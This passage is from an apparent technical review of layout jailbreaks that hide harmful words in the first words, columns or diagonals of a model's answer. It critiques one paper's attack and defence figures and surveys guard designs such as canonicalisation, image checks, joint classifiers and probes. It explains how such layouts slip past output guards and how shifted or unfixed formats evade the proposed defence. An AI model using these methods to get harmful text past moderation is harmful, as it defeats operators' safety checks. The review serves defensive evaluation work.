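| GPT-4 | 96% | 90% | 89% | 84% | 89% | 92% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99% | 90% | 81% | 87% | 89% | 92% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 100% | 90% | 89% | 91% | 89% | 93% |
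| Llama 4 Maverick | 100% | 88% | 83% | 90% | 86% | 91% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 93% | 81% | 76% | 82% | 79% | 84% |
| Claude | 70% | 61% | 66% | 67% | 64% | 64% |
| Grok 4 | 100% | 90% | 80% | 89% | 88% | 92% |

No guard made much difference. OpenAI's did best, but it lowered the average across all seven models only from 94% to 81%. HarmAug was trained on disguised text, yet it lowered the average only to 87%. WildGuard did not do meaningfully better than Llama Guard 4.

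The format mattered less than the target model. With OpenAI's guard, five formats averaged between 80% and 84% across the models, and the corner format averaged 74%. Reasoning before answering didn't protect the target model much. Without a guard, the attack worked almost every time on both DeepSeek-R1, which reasons, and DeepSeek-V3, which normally doesn't.

Claude was the exception, and its own behaviour explains most of its lower scores. OpenAI's guard reduced Claude's average only from 70% to 66%. Mou and colleagues observed that Claude sometimes refused because the sensitive content appeared in its intermediate reasoning. But this resistance was fragile, and the ASR without a guard rose from 68% to 97.6% when they added two further kinds of instruction to the prompt.

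The preprint doesn't state how many attempts each score is based on. Nearly all the repetition scores, both for its guards and without a guard, are multiples of a third of a percentage point, allowing for inconsistent rounding. This suggests about 300 attempts per score, which would be enough to make the main finding solid. For example, an ASR of 57.3% from 300 attempts would have a 95% confidence interval of about 52% to 63%.

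### "Exceeding 75%"

In the abstract on their ICML page, Mou and colleagues claim that the attack "consistently maintains a success rate exceeding 75%" against advanced guards such as OpenAI's. With that guard, the success rate on the repetition task exceeds 75% in 32 of the 42 combinations of model and format. The average is 81%, so "on average" would have been accurate where "consistently" is not. Claude's scores range from 57.3% to 77.3%, and only one of its six formats is above 75%. Gemini 2.5 Pro falls just short in three formats, and Grok 4 in one.

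On the summary task, the claim fails completely. Every score with OpenAI's guard lies between 43% and 71.2%.

The ICML appendix wrongly states that the ASR against Llama Guard is above 85% for all the target models. Its own scores for Claude are 57% to 69.3%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro exceeds 85% in only two formats.

An attack that works on half of all attempts is still a serious problem for an operator, because a user can try again. But a more cautious target model can bring the rate well below 75%, so someone comparing products can't assume that the attack will succeed at least that often against every model behind such a guard.

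### Summary scores that match too well

Mou and colleagues explain the lower summary scores by suggesting that a model sometimes drops or softens harmful words when it condenses a text. That is plausible, but the size of the drop hardly varies. Here are the scores for Claude with OpenAI's guard:

| Position of the hidden words | Repetition | Three quarters of that | Summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line beginnings | 67.3% | 50.5% | 50.5% |
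| Line ends | 61.7% | 46.3% | 46.3% |
| Line middles | 67.3% | 50.5% | 50.5% |
| Corners | 57.3% | 43.0% | 43.0% |
| Diagonal | 77.3% | 58.0% | 58.0% |
| No fixed place | 65.3% | 49.0% | 49.0% |

The preprint has 126 such pairs of scores for SpatialJB with a guard, covering seven models, six formats and three guards. In every pair, the summary score is 75% of the repetition score, to within rounding. For the three rival attacks, every summary score is 62% of the repetition score.

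If the two sets of scores came from separate experiments, very few pairs would match to a tenth of a point, even if condensing a text really did remove a quarter of the successes. With about 300 attempts per score, chance would typically move each one by two or three points. Mou and colleagues present the summary scores as experimental results, but the most likely explanation is that someone calculated them from the repetition scores, perhaps as placeholders for results still to come.

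In the ICML version, 125 of the 126 pairs still match. The new scores for WildGuard and HarmAug don't follow the ratio exactly, so they may be real measurements. One row without a guard, Grok 4's, has also changed. Its six summary scores were all 75.0% in the preprint, exactly three quarters of its perfect repetition scores, but they range from 72.6% to 75.7% in the ICML version. The researchers may have rerun that part of the experiment.

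Unless the match is explained, the summary scores shouldn't count as independent evidence, either for the attack or against the claim of 75%. They also can't show that SpatialJB works on tasks that require more than copying. The repetition scores show no such pattern, but they would be more credible if another group had obtained similar results.

As of October 2026, nobody appears to have independently reproduced the results, and no reply or critique seems to have been published. *Spatial Layout Jailbreak*, an entry in the attack catalogue kept by Promptfoo, which makes testing tools for language models, states that independent reproduction "is not documented". The entry repeats the claims about 75% and about attention falling off exponentially with distance, but doesn't test them.

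### Why the rival attacks did so badly

Three of the rival attacks disguise text with an encoding. One uses Base64, and another translates requests into Zulu, a language in which models have had less safety training. The third uses Ubbi Dubbi, a children's language game that inserts "ub" before vowels ("hello" becomes "hubellubo"). Their ASR on the repetition task was 7% to 16% without a guard and about 5% to 15% with one. Mou and colleagues call the gap of more than 80 points a "qualitative leap".

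The gap is little evidence about guards, because the encodings seldom got the target models to produce the harmful message even in the tests without a guard. A fairer measure of an output guard is the share of attempts it let through, counting only those that succeeded without it. The table estimates this share for OpenAI's guard by dividing the average with the guard by the average without it, and includes the two attacks that the ICML version adds. PAP uses persuasive arguments, and SATA masks harmful words and gets the model to work them out through a simple side task.

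| Attack | ASR without a guard | ASR with OpenAI's guard | Successes that the guard missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpatialJB | 94% | 81% | 86% |
| PAP | 18% | 14% | 81% |
| Base64 | 10% | 7% | 73% |
| Zulu | 13% | 9% | 72% |
| Ubbi Dubbi | 13% | 9% | 72% |
| SATA | 26% | 15% | 59% |

On this measure, SpatialJB still scores higher than the encodings, but by 13 or 14 points instead of about 70. OpenAI's guard apparently missed most of the disguised text that reached it, whatever the disguise. SpatialJB's main advantage in these tests was that the target models complied with it.

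The percentages in the last column are rough because the division behind them assumes that the researchers scored the same answers with and without the guard, which can't be true throughout. The Zulu attack succeeded slightly more often with WildGuard than without it on four of the seven models, rising from 10.3% to 12.5% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. An output guard can only block answers, so at least some of the columns must come from separate runs.

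The choice and treatment of rival attacks also favoured SpatialJB. The preprint's introduction says Ubbi Dubbi succeeded about 90% of the time on GPT in an earlier test, but the tables give it 9% to 15% on all seven models. Developers may have trained newer models to resist it, or the earlier test may have used an easier standard of success. Either way, a drop of that size needs an explanation before the lower figure can serve as a benchmark. The tables also include no other layout attacks, such as FlipAttack, the text-reversing method of Liu and colleagues, or messages in ASCII art.

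Testing SpatialJB's instructions without the layout would also have helped. Perhaps the target models complied because the request looked like a writing exercise, and would have complied just as often if the hidden words had been together in the middle of the text. This test would show how much scattering the words helps to get an answer from the target model, as well as to get that answer past the guard.

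### SpatialD's five readings

SpatialD, the defence Mou and colleagues propose, checks an answer after the target model has written it. It extracts words from the positions where the attack puts them and gives them to the guard in a row, without retraining the guard.

For the text about Mondays, the software first rebuilds the grid, which has three lines of seven words. It then extracts five readings:

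| Reading | Words extracted |
|---|---|
| First word of each line | Mondays Are Terrible |
| Last word of each line | plans start in |
| Middle word of each line | coffee better spoil |
| Four corners of the text | Mondays plans Terrible in |
| Diagonal from the top left | Mondays there can't |

Llama Guard classifies each reading. If it labels any of them unsafe, the software replaces the answer with a refusal. Otherwise, the user gets the original text. Here, the reading of the line beginnings would reveal the insult. The ordinary reading isn't one of the five, so an operator would still have to run the usual check on the whole answer.

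Extraction makes sensible use of what the guard can already do, because it removes the filler and puts the scattered words next to each other. Llama Guard may miss an insult scattered through three lines of praise, but the extracted text, "Mondays Are Terrible", is almost an ordinary sentence. Extraction should help whether the guard misses the insult because the filler dilutes it or because its words are far apart.

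The published procedure treats a text as a rectangle with a first, middle and last column, but the lines of a real answer, such as a poem, differ in length. If one line had nine words and the rest had seven, the last column would contain only one word. An operator would have to take the middle and last word of each line instead.

The corner format poses a different problem because the paper describes it in two ways. One description puts the words at the four corners of the whole text, which is also where SpatialD looks for them. The other puts them at the start and end of every line. In the second arrangement, a ten-line answer could hold twenty words, and the corner reading would recover only four. The readings of line beginnings and line ends would recover the rest, but as two separate lists, each of which might look harmless.

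### How well the defence worked

To test SpatialD, the researchers used five target models: GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen-long. The harmful prompts came from JailBench, a Chinese safety benchmark. The defence success rate is the share of all cases in which the defence succeeded:

| Position of the hidden words | Average | Lowest and highest model |
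|---|---|---|
| Line beginnings | 90.5% | 85% to 95% |
| Line ends | 87% | 80% to 95% |
| Corners | 81% | 72.5% to 90% |
| Line middles | 80.5% | 72.5% to 95% |
| Diagonal | 77% | 65% to 92.5% |

All the individual scores are multiples of 2.5%, which suggests 40 cases for each combination of model and format, so a single score is imprecise. The lowest, 65% for DeepSeek-V3 on the diagonal, is compatible with a true rate between about 50% and 78%. Each average covers about 200 cases, so the gap between line beginnings and the diagonal is probably real, but the order of the middles, corners and diagonal could easily be due to chance.

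DeepSeek-V3 is the only model that clearly appears in both the attack and the defence tests. When Llama Guard 4 read the model's answers in the ordinary way, the attack succeeded in 91% of attempts using line beginnings and 93% using the diagonal. With SpatialD, 7.5% and 35% of cases got through, respectively. The prompts differed, so the comparison is rough, but the improvement is far too large to come from chance.

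The 35% is puzzling, though. In the attack tests, software extracted the hidden message from DeepSeek-V3's diagonal answers every time. If SpatialD extracts words the same way, it should have found the messages too, and the failures would have to come from Llama Guard not flagging messages that SpatialD had extracted correctly. Alternatively, the JailBench prompts may have produced longer messages that the model placed less accurately. The remedy would be a better guard in the first case and more flexible extraction in the second. Giving Llama Guard the same messages in plain text would help show which explanation is right.

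It's also unclear how the defence results count cases where the target model refused, or garbled the layout so badly that nothing harmful remained. If they count as successful defences, SpatialD's scores include attacks that had already failed. This could make a large difference to the Claude results, since an unprotected Claude model resisted about 30% of attempts in the attack tests. Scores for the same prompts with SpatialD switched off would settle the question, but the defence results don't include them.

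The results leave out the format with no fixed places, which SpatialD doesn't cover. With OpenAI's guard, this format had an ASR of 81% on the repetition task, about as high as most of the others. An attacker who knew about SpatialD could simply use this format.

Mou and colleagues acknowledge that small shifts can also defeat the defence. Suppose the last line about Mondays were "Even terrible weather can't spoil the walk." A person looking for the insult would still notice "terrible", one word in from the margin. But the reading of the line beginnings would now be "Mondays Are Even", and none of the other four readings would contain "terrible". The target model may make such shifts by accident, so an attacker could benefit without knowing about the defence. Adding more readings would catch more of these shifts, but it would also require more checks and create more chances of a false alarm.

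Mou and colleagues give no false positive rate, even for the existing five readings. They show one harmless hidden message that SpatialD correctly allowed, but all the prompts in the defence test were harmful, so the scores don't measure over-blocking. Ordinary answers could well cause false positives, because the extracted words lose the context that made them harmless. A recipe whose steps begin "Beat the eggs", "Whip the cream" and "Cut the cake" gives the reading "Beat Whip Cut". Llama Guard might allow that, but finding out how often it blocks such readings would require a test on many recipes, poems, lists and tables.

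## Recovering hidden readings before classification

SpatialD finds "Mondays are terrible" because its makers knew that the attack might put words at the start of lines. An operator rarely knows which layout the next attacker will choose, or whether a text hides anything. A more general defence is canonicalisation, which rewrites a text into a standard linear form before a guard classifies it.

Some inputs only need to be converted to one standard form before they are checked. *CARE* (2026) describes a checker for the shell commands that AI agents run. It strips wrappers, tidies quotation marks and decodes disguised parts in a fixed order, so that later checks work on the same version of the command. The stated goal is "bounded normalization, not full semantic recovery".

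A page of text has no single correct version, because the message could run down a column, along a diagonal or across the page as usual. A canonicaliser for layouts therefore has to produce several candidates:

1. Look for unusual structure, such as single letters stacked under one another.
2. Produce candidate readings by following the structure.
3. Classify the original and every candidate, and block the text if the guard labels any of them unsafe.

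If HELLO runs downwards in the sentence "She wrote HELLO in red", software could detect the five stacked letters, read down the column and put the word back where the column starts. The classifier would then check both the original text and the repaired sentence. Keeping the rest of the sentence helps because "kill" alone looks more harmful than "kill a Python process".

*Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol* (2026) describes a filter that already checks 93 patterns against four versions of each input: the original, one with look-alike characters replaced, one with repeated characters compressed, and one in lower case. All four keep the words in the same order, but the filter could also check a fifth version, produced by reading the text down its columns.

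A language model could replace a fixed program for producing the readings, since worked examples helped GPT-4 rebuild vertical words. Reading ASCII art requires recognising the drawn characters rather than changing the reading order, and training has so far taught models to recognise familiar phrases better than new ones.

### Detecting unusual structure

The average number of characters per token is one signal that takes little compute to measure. Tokenizers have long tokens for common words but have to build unfamiliar strings out of short ones. In *Broken-Token*, Zychlinski and Kainan (2025) give the example of a 613-character passage that takes up 128 tokens in English and 294 in a simple cipher, which lowers the average from 4.8 characters per token to 2.1.

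The researchers applied five disguises, including Base64 and reversed text, to about 20,000 English prompts. A threshold of 2.7 to 2.9 characters per token, depending on the tokenizer, separated disguised prompts from ordinary ones with over 99% accuracy. The individual accuracies imply that the filter wrongly flagged roughly 0.4% to 1.2% of the ordinary prompts. Chinese and Arabic also produce short tokens, so the researchers added a second tokenizer to tell those languages apart from disguised English.

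Zychlinski and Kainan didn't test layouts, but the tokenizer examples from earlier sections suggest what would happen:

- **Vertical text** should stand out, since the word "vertical" written downwards averaged one character per token. In a long message, the ordinary words would hide this, but the researchers also describe a filter that checks a few tokens at a time.
- **ASCII art** could go either way. Some tokenizers put dozens of spaces into one token, so a drawing with wide gaps could have more characters per token than prose.
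- **Scattered text** should pass, because it consists of ordinary words.

Another signal comes from research on scanned documents. *Evaluating Multimodal Large Language Models on Vertically Written Japanese Text* (Sasagawa, Kurita and Kawahara, 2025) searched for Japanese pages with vertical writing by counting the dark pixels in each row and column of the image. A page was a candidate if the counts varied more between columns than between rows, relative to their averages. Candidates then went through a slower check of character positions, and people made the final selection.

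The same test on typed characters would miss a single vertical word. In the HELLO example, the rows contain 14, 1, 1, 1 and 1 letters, which is more uneven than the columns, so the page as a whole looks horizontal. Looking for individual columns that stand out would work better. The HELLO column contains five letters, and no other column has more than one. But if an attacker filled the blank space with random letters, every column would have about the same number.

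A detector should select texts for extra readings rather than block them, because legitimate prompts may match its patterns. *Reflex-Guard* (2026) makes this point about its own preprocessor, which looks for encoded text and known attack templates. Neither signal helps with scattered text, so an operator would have to check extra readings of almost every text with several lines.

### How many readings there are

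Suppose a text has 8 lines of 10 words, and the hidden message uses one word from each line. There are then 10⁸, or 100 million, possible readings.

*DecipherGuard* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) reports a median of 333 milliseconds per check for an 8-billion-parameter guard on a single graphics card. At that speed, checking all the readings one after another would take about 385 days. More hardware would shorten this, but no operator could check every reading of every message.

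Simple rules reduce the number enormously:

| Rule for choosing the words | Readings | Time at 333 ms each |
|---|---|---|
| Any word from each line | 100,000,000 | 385 days |
| One fixed column, shifting by up to one word on any line | 6,561 | 36 minutes |
| The first or second word of each line | 256 | 85 seconds |
| The same position on every line, or a straight diagonal | 16 | 5 seconds |

The 16 readings in the last row are the ten columns and six diagonals that cross all eight lines. They would catch a regular message but miss one whose third word is shifted one place to the right. SpatialD has the same weakness. Allowing for that shift takes 2⁸, or 256, readings even if only the beginnings of lines are checked.

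Software could build up readings word by word and drop those that stop making sense, which might find a scattered sentence without trying every combination. But the 100 million combinations probably include many sensible sentences that nobody intended, some of them offensive, and the better the search is at finding hidden messages, the more of these it will find too.

### What the extra readings cost harmless users

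Suppose the guard wrongly flags 1% of harmless readings, and its mistakes on different readings are independent. The chance that it passes all n readings of a harmless text is 0.99 to the power of n, so the chance of at least one false alarm is:

```
1 − 0.99ⁿ
```

| Readings | Harmless texts flagged |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 5 | 4.9% |
| 16 | 14.9% |
| 50 | 39.5% |
| 256 | 92.4% |

The figure of 39.5% is an illustration, because real mistakes wouldn't be independent. The readings come from the same text and often share words. With 50 readings, the overall rate could range from 1%, if the guard always made its mistakes on the same texts, to 50%, if no two mistakes fell on the same text.

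The assumed 1% false positive rate may also be too low. In Meta's own test, Llama Guard 4 wrongly flagged 11% of safe English answers, and at that rate five independent readings would flag 44% of harmless texts. An operator could compensate by raising the guard's threshold, but keeping the overall rate at 1% with 50 readings would require a rate of only 0.02% per reading. At that threshold, the guard would miss more of the harmful messages.

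The detector can reduce false alarms. If it selected only 2% of harmless texts for the 50 extra readings, those readings would flag about 0.8% of all harmless texts. But these false alarms would affect people whose work has unusual line breaks or columns, and the chatbot might block them often.

Programmers would be among them. Here are three harmless commands, which print a column from a guest list, print the list's first five lines and stop a program:

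```
cut -d, -f2 guests.csv
head -n 5 guests.csv
kill 4312
```

The first words of the lines are "cut head kill". The last words of a poem's lines can cause a similar problem, because rhymes such as "die", "lie" and "cry" look grim together. A first-aid table might list "poison", "burns" and "choking" in one column. In a diagram, a box labelled "Start" could sit above one labelled "Fire drill", so reading down the first words gives "Start Fire".

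A guard may also treat odd-looking text as a sign of bad intent. *SinoGlyphBench* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) disguised Chinese texts by splitting characters into their parts or replacing the parts with similar symbols from other scripts. Twelve general-purpose models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, assigned moderation labels to the original and disguised texts. The disguises raised the miss rate for harmful texts by 6.1 percentage points and the rate of wrongly flagged harmless or unclear texts by 4.7 points.

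False positives rose about as much, by 4.8 points, when the researchers left the important words unchanged and disguised only the text around them. The models apparently treated the strange writing itself as a sign of harm, or misread the context because of it. Wang and colleagues didn't test layouts, but their warning against using visual irregularity as evidence of harm applies equally to columns and diagrams.

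A test of canonicalisation should therefore include harmless texts with the same structure as the attacks. *SingGuard-NSFA* (2026) does this for other disguises by pairing each risky example with a harmless one. Its harmless example for noise characters inserted into words is a question about order "A7B3D". A layout test might pair a scattered insult with an ordinary poem, or a vertical slur with a column of sums.

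### Decoding known disguises

Canonicalisation works well when the software has a rule for reversing the disguise. *Baszta* (2026) describes a Polish safety classifier with a canonicaliser that repairs look-alike letters, spaced-out words, repeated characters and numbers used as letters, but leaves web addresses, emails and ordinary numbers alone. On 520 prompts, spacing out the letters changed 10.0% of the classifier's labels, and the repair cut this to 2.4%. For look-alike letters, the repair cut the changes from 5.5% to zero. The repair made no difference when the testers removed the accents from Polish letters, which the canonicaliser is designed not to restore.

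The result for spaced letters also applies to a column of letters with nothing beside it, because joining the lines produces spaced letters. It does not apply to a column inside a sentence.

DecipherGuard has a stronger headline result. Yang, Fu and colleagues applied ten jailbreak methods to 1,879 unsafe prompts, which made 18,790 jailbreak prompts, and kept 15,032 of them for testing. DecipherGuard blocked 94.05%, compared with 28.67% to 57.48% for three other guards. (The paper's introduction gives 92.09% instead.)

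Only three of the ten methods disguise the text in a way that DecipherGuard decodes, and none uses layout. Most of the others are pretexts or templates. The decoder recognises Base64, translates Zulu into English, and tries every shift of the Caesar cipher, which moves each letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. It then passes the result to a version of Llama Guard 3, a 2024 guard, that the researchers had trained further on jailbreak prompts. The share of prompts blocked rose sharply for all three disguises:

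| Disguise | Llama Guard 3 | DecipherGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Base64 | 2.6% | 98.7% |
| Caesar cipher | 4.8% | 84.9% |
| Zulu | 32.7% | 76.3% |

The extra training improved the overall score more than decoding did, though. Across all ten methods, the original guard blocked 57.65% in this comparison. Adding only the decoder raised that to 76.23%, and adding only the training raised it to 92.31%. Using both gave 94.05%, less than two percentage points more than training alone.

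The extra training used examples of the same ten methods as the test. The paper describes these examples as jailbreak prompts labelled "unsafe", so the guard may have learned to flag any text in Base64 or Zulu, regardless of its meaning. The test can't rule this out, because its harmless prompts were 2,000 ordinary instructions from a public collection called Alpaca, not harmless messages in Base64 or Zulu.

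Yang, Fu and colleagues report figures that imply DecipherGuard raises more false alarms than the original guard, although they claim it raises fewer. They combine the share of attacks blocked and the false positive rate into one score. Working backwards from that score gives a false positive rate of about 0.1% for the original guard and 1.1% for DecipherGuard. Nearly all the increase comes from the training, since the rate stays at about 0.1% with only the decoder.

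That last figure is encouraging for decoding in general but is weak evidence about layouts. An ordinary sentence usually isn't valid Base64, so the decoder leaves it alone. A layout canonicaliser has no such clear test for when to leave text alone, because it can extract the first word of each line from any page, whether or not those words mean anything together.

DecipherGuard's treatment of the Caesar cipher is a better model for handling layouts. It tries up to 25 shifts and uses a fast language detector to choose the version that looks most like English, so the slow guard checks only one text. The decoding stage adds 37.7 milliseconds, or 11%. A dictionary could similarly pick out the columns that spell words in vertical text. It would help less with scattered text, because every candidate reading consists of real words.

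### A disguise the filter wasn't built for

Handling an unexpected disguise matters more for canonicalisation than reversing a known one. Rahman and Kim (2026), in *The Framing Gap*, tested this with an AI agent running on GPT-4o, a model from 2024. The agent held a secret code while reading web pages that contained instructions to send the code to an outsider in disguised form. A filter checked the outgoing message.

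The first filter searched for the exact code. Leaks fell from 56.7% of attempts without a filter to 50.0% with this one. The second filter removed separators and decoded several encodings before searching. It stopped every leak in 120 attempts that used the plain code or one of five disguises the researchers had planned for, including reversed and spaced-out text.

They then tried three disguises that the second filter couldn't reverse, and the code leaked in 33.3% of attempts. This average makes the filter look better than it was, because the filter stopped none of the new attacks. With one of the disguises, a cipher called ROT13, the code leaked in all 20 attempts. With the other two, it didn't leak even without a filter, because GPT-4o never sent the code in a usable form.

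The filter also had an easier job than a guard that checks layouts, because it searched for a known string, whereas a guard has to judge whether an unknown message is harmful. If the filter failed completely against a new disguise, we should expect a layout canonicaliser to do no better against a new arrangement. Random letters caused a similar failure in Rusert's column regrouping, and SpatialD has no way to read words without fixed positions.

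An attacker still has to choose a disguise that the model can produce. When Rahman and Kim asked GPT-4o directly to encode the secret, it managed five of six encodings but always failed at base32. A target model may likewise be unable to write a complicated layout. That would limit hidden answers more than hidden requests, because an attacker can prepare a request's layout with ordinary software.

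Rahman and Kim recommend restricting where an agent may send data, whatever the data looks like, rather than trying to detect each encoding. This wouldn't stop a hidden answer in a chatbot, because the answer goes to the user who asked for it. A chatbot's operator could instead join the lines of every answer before displaying it, which would destroy most columns and diagonals. But this would also ruin poems, tables and code, and a reader could still pick out the first words of complete sentences.

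### Turning the text into an image

An operator could turn the text into an image and give it to a model that accepts images, instead of guessing reading orders. Letters that are above one another on the page would then also be close together in the model's input. Llama Guard 4 accepts images, so an operator could try this without building a new guard. However, there doesn't seem to be a published test of any guard that checks typed layouts this way.

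The study of Japanese documents shows that receiving the page as an image doesn't guarantee reading it. Sasagawa and colleagues generated pages of Japanese text in horizontal and vertical writing and asked vision models to transcribe them. They measured the character error rate, the number of corrections needed to fix the transcript as a share of the length of the correct text. It can exceed 100% if a model adds a lot of text that isn't there. These are the results for pages with a single block of text:

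| Model | Horizontal | Vertical | Vertical, after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 7.8% | 112% | 0.1% |
| InternVL3 8B | 0.5% | 81% | 0.6% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 3.1% | 20.3% | 0.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.9% | 18.2% | Not trained |
| GPT-5 | 2.1% | 21.3% | Not trained |

GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning and sometimes returned nothing, which raised its error rate. Newer models may do better, but all five models tested did much worse on vertical text, even though vertical writing is normal in Japanese.

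Training the three open models on about 18,000 generated pages of horizontal and vertical text almost eliminated their errors. Qwen had sometimes read vertical pages across the rows, and the training taught it the right order. A developer could generate training pages for a guard just as easily, since a simple program can write any sentence down a column or along a diagonal.

On 100 real documents, however, most of the improvement disappeared. With repeated passages removed from the transcripts, Qwen's error rate fell from 88.5% to 40.5%, but Gemma's barely changed and InternVL3's rose from 66.5% to 73.5%. The generated pages were plain black text on white, while the real ones had pictures, captions and more varied designs. A guard trained on neat, generated columns might likewise fail when an attacker's columns are less regular.

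In Wang and colleagues' tests on disguised Chinese, images improved results for one disguise and worsened them for another. They measured how often models that had labelled the original text correctly also labelled the disguised version correctly. For symbols from other scripts, the share rose from 76.2% with text to 80.7% with images. For characters split into their parts, it fell from 83.6% to 78.1%. (Two of the 12 models couldn't take images, so the comparison is slightly uneven.) Warning the models about disguised writing raised these shares by only one or two points. An image check should therefore supplement the text check rather than replace it.

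Image size also affects the detection of ASCII art, and the best size varies. Hua and West found that two Chinese-built models detected about 70% of offensive words drawn with harmless Chinese words when the image was a fifth of its full size, but none at full size. Size hardly affected Grok 4.1 Fast for most kinds of text used to fill the drawings. Hua and West recommend shrinking images before moderation and combining several models. Adding sizes or models can catch more insults, but it can also flag more harmless drawings.

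Images probably help least with scattered text. A person who didn't know to check the first words of the three cheerful lines about Mondays would probably read across and notice nothing. A vision model would have the same difficulty unless it was instructed to check the beginnings of lines, and software can extract those words from the text with less computation.

The image must also match what the reader sees. Columns of letters line up in a fixed-width font but not in most others, and a narrow phone screen breaks long lines in different places than a laptop does. The user can also copy the answer into another program that displays it differently. To cover these cases, a guard would have to render the text in several fonts and widths, and each version would add false alarms, as each extra reading does.

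## Checking the prompt, the answer and the model's internal state together

Canonicalisation and images both make a disguised text easier for a guard to read. An operator can also check the other side of the conversation, which the attacker often leaves in plain text. A request written in vertical letters will usually get an answer in ordinary prose, which an output guard can read. Someone who wants an insult hidden in the first words of a poem has to ask for that arrangement, and an input guard can read the request. If one side were always in plain text, no layout attack could get past both guards.

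### One disguised side

When the request is hidden, the argument works only if the answer makes sense by itself, as step-by-step instructions do. A reply such as "Yes, the second one" is unclear without the request. Llama Guard 4's template includes the request with the answer, which normally solves this problem, but here the guard can't read the request.

The argument seems to apply well to SpatialJB when the answer is hidden. In the repetition task, the prompt has to contain both the insult and the instructions for laying it out, so an input guard might notice either. Mou and colleagues put guards only on the answers, so their results don't show how many of the attacks an input guard would have stopped. Some prompts would give an input guard less evidence. For example, a user could ask the model to put its honest opinion of Mondays in the first words of the lines, and then only the formatting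 request would stand out.

Unusual formatting is a poor reason to block a request, because teachers ask for acrostics and programmers ask for titles in ASCII art. If 1,000 users ask for hidden words and 10 of them want to hide abuse, a guard that blocks every such request wrongly blocks the other 990 users.

The formatting instructions are more useful for working out how to read the answer. If the prompt asks for a message in the first words of the lines, a guard needs to check only that reading instead of millions of others. This could work even for the format with no fixed places, because the prompt in the repetition task contains the words to look for. SpatialD doesn't use the prompt this way, and nobody seems to have tested a guard that does.

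### Two disguised sides

An attacker can also disguise both the request and the answer. Mou and colleagues tested this by combining SpatialJB with FlipAttack, which reverses the text of the request. Of 521 harmful answers obtained with FlipAttack, 415 (80%) that Llama Guard could originally detect passed as safe after SpatialJB rearranged them. This isn't a success rate for the whole attack, because it covers only attempts that had already produced harmful answers. The test also had no input guard.

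Better evidence comes from *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. It reports that testers got past a pair of separate guards by disguising the prompt and having the model disguise its answer. The testers split a harmful request into harmless-looking pieces for the model to reassemble. Some answers used innocent names for sensitive things, so they were hard to interpret for a guard that hadn't received the prompt.

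Such disguises make the answers worse. Claude Opus 4 answered 74.2% of a set of difficult science questions correctly in plain text, but only 49% and 32.3% under two attacks that disguised both the prompt and the answer. Neither attack is described as using layout.

Even when the request and the answer are both disguised, the prompt usually has to include instructions for reading the request and arranging the answer. The target model must be able to read those instructions, so a guard can look for them. They will become a less reliable clue as models improve, because a model that can recognize text written in a column without help doesn't need to be told about it.

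### One classifier for the whole exchange

Suppose a user asks the model to call a surprise party "the dentist appointment", and the model replies that the dentist appointment is at six and guests should bring balloons. A guard that received only the reply might detect something odd, but it couldn't connect the phrase to the party. A joint classifier can make that connection because it receives the prompt and the reply together.

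Cunningham and colleagues call their guard an exchange classifier. It checks the prompt first. As the target model writes, it checks each new batch of tokens together with everything before it and can stop the answer partway. Llama Guard 4 also checks answers together with their prompts, but the output guard in Anthropic's older system received only the answer.

The researchers paid testers to look for jailbreaks that would work on eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They counted a "high-risk vulnerability" when one attack got answers to more than five of the questions, each at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's. They compared four systems, the last of which adds a probe, a very cheap classifier that uses the target model's internal state:

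| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 1,000 queries | Real traffic refused | Relative computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output guards | 13 in 695,000 queries | 0.019 | 0.073% | 100 |
| One joint classifier | 2 in 226,000 | 0.009 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Small joint classifier, then a larger one | 5 in 569,000 | 0.009 | 0.036% | 28 |
| Probe, then a joint classifier | 1 in 198,000 | 0.005 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

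The joint classifier had about half the vulnerability rate of the separate guards, but its rate is based on only two vulnerabilities. If the two systems were equally good, the joint classifier would still have two or fewer of the 15 vulnerabilities about one time in four by chance. The three joint systems together had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, which is harder to explain by chance, though the later systems also used newer models.

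Joint reading may not explain all of the first improvement either. The older system checked answers with a small model, while the joint classifier used a larger one, Claude Haiku 3.5, for everything. The researchers could have separated the effect of joint reading from that of model size by giving the larger model the answers without the prompts.

The vulnerability rates aren't detection rates, because most of the testers' queries would presumably have failed anyway. Nearly all real traffic is probably harmless, so the false positive rate can't be much higher than the refusal rate. The refusal rates are far below the 11% of safe answers that Llama Guard 4 flagged in Meta's test, but Anthropic's classifiers cover only weapons. A guard against insults, the kind of content in most of Mou and colleagues' tests, has to judge much more everyday language.

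Cunningham and colleagues compare the last system's refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% reported for the first version in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025). But their own reimplementation of the first version had a refusal rate of only 0.073%, so most of the drop came before the switch to a joint classifier. The fall in cost is more impressive. The first version added 23.7% to the cost of running the model, while Anthropic's *next generation constitutional classifiers* reports that the new system adds about 1%.

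The testers could choose their own disguises, but the paper gives no separate results for layouts. With automated tools and considerable effort, experts outside the paid programme also found jailbreaks that worked against the third system on all the questions.

### What the target model has decoded

If the target model decodes a column of letters as "lantern" and then explains how to make one, its internal state must represent lanterns. For each token, every layer of a model computes a long list of numbers, called activations. A linear probe multiplies each number by a weight learned from labelled examples and adds the results to get a harmfulness score. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) cites earlier work in which such probes often detected risky conversations sooner and more efficiently than classifiers that read the text.

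Probes add little computation because the target model already computes the activations they use. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on a model with 27 billion parameters needs about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a separate guard model with 4 billion parameters.

The best evidence that probes can detect disguised meaning comes from ciphers. In *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*, He, Sel and colleagues (2026) trained a probe on plain text and tested it on five ciphers. When the model, Llama 3.1 8B, couldn't read the ciphers, the probe scored a harmful exchange above a harmless one about 60% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. After the researchers trained the model to read the ciphers, without changing the probe, this rose to as much as 98.85%, close to the 99.90% for plain text.

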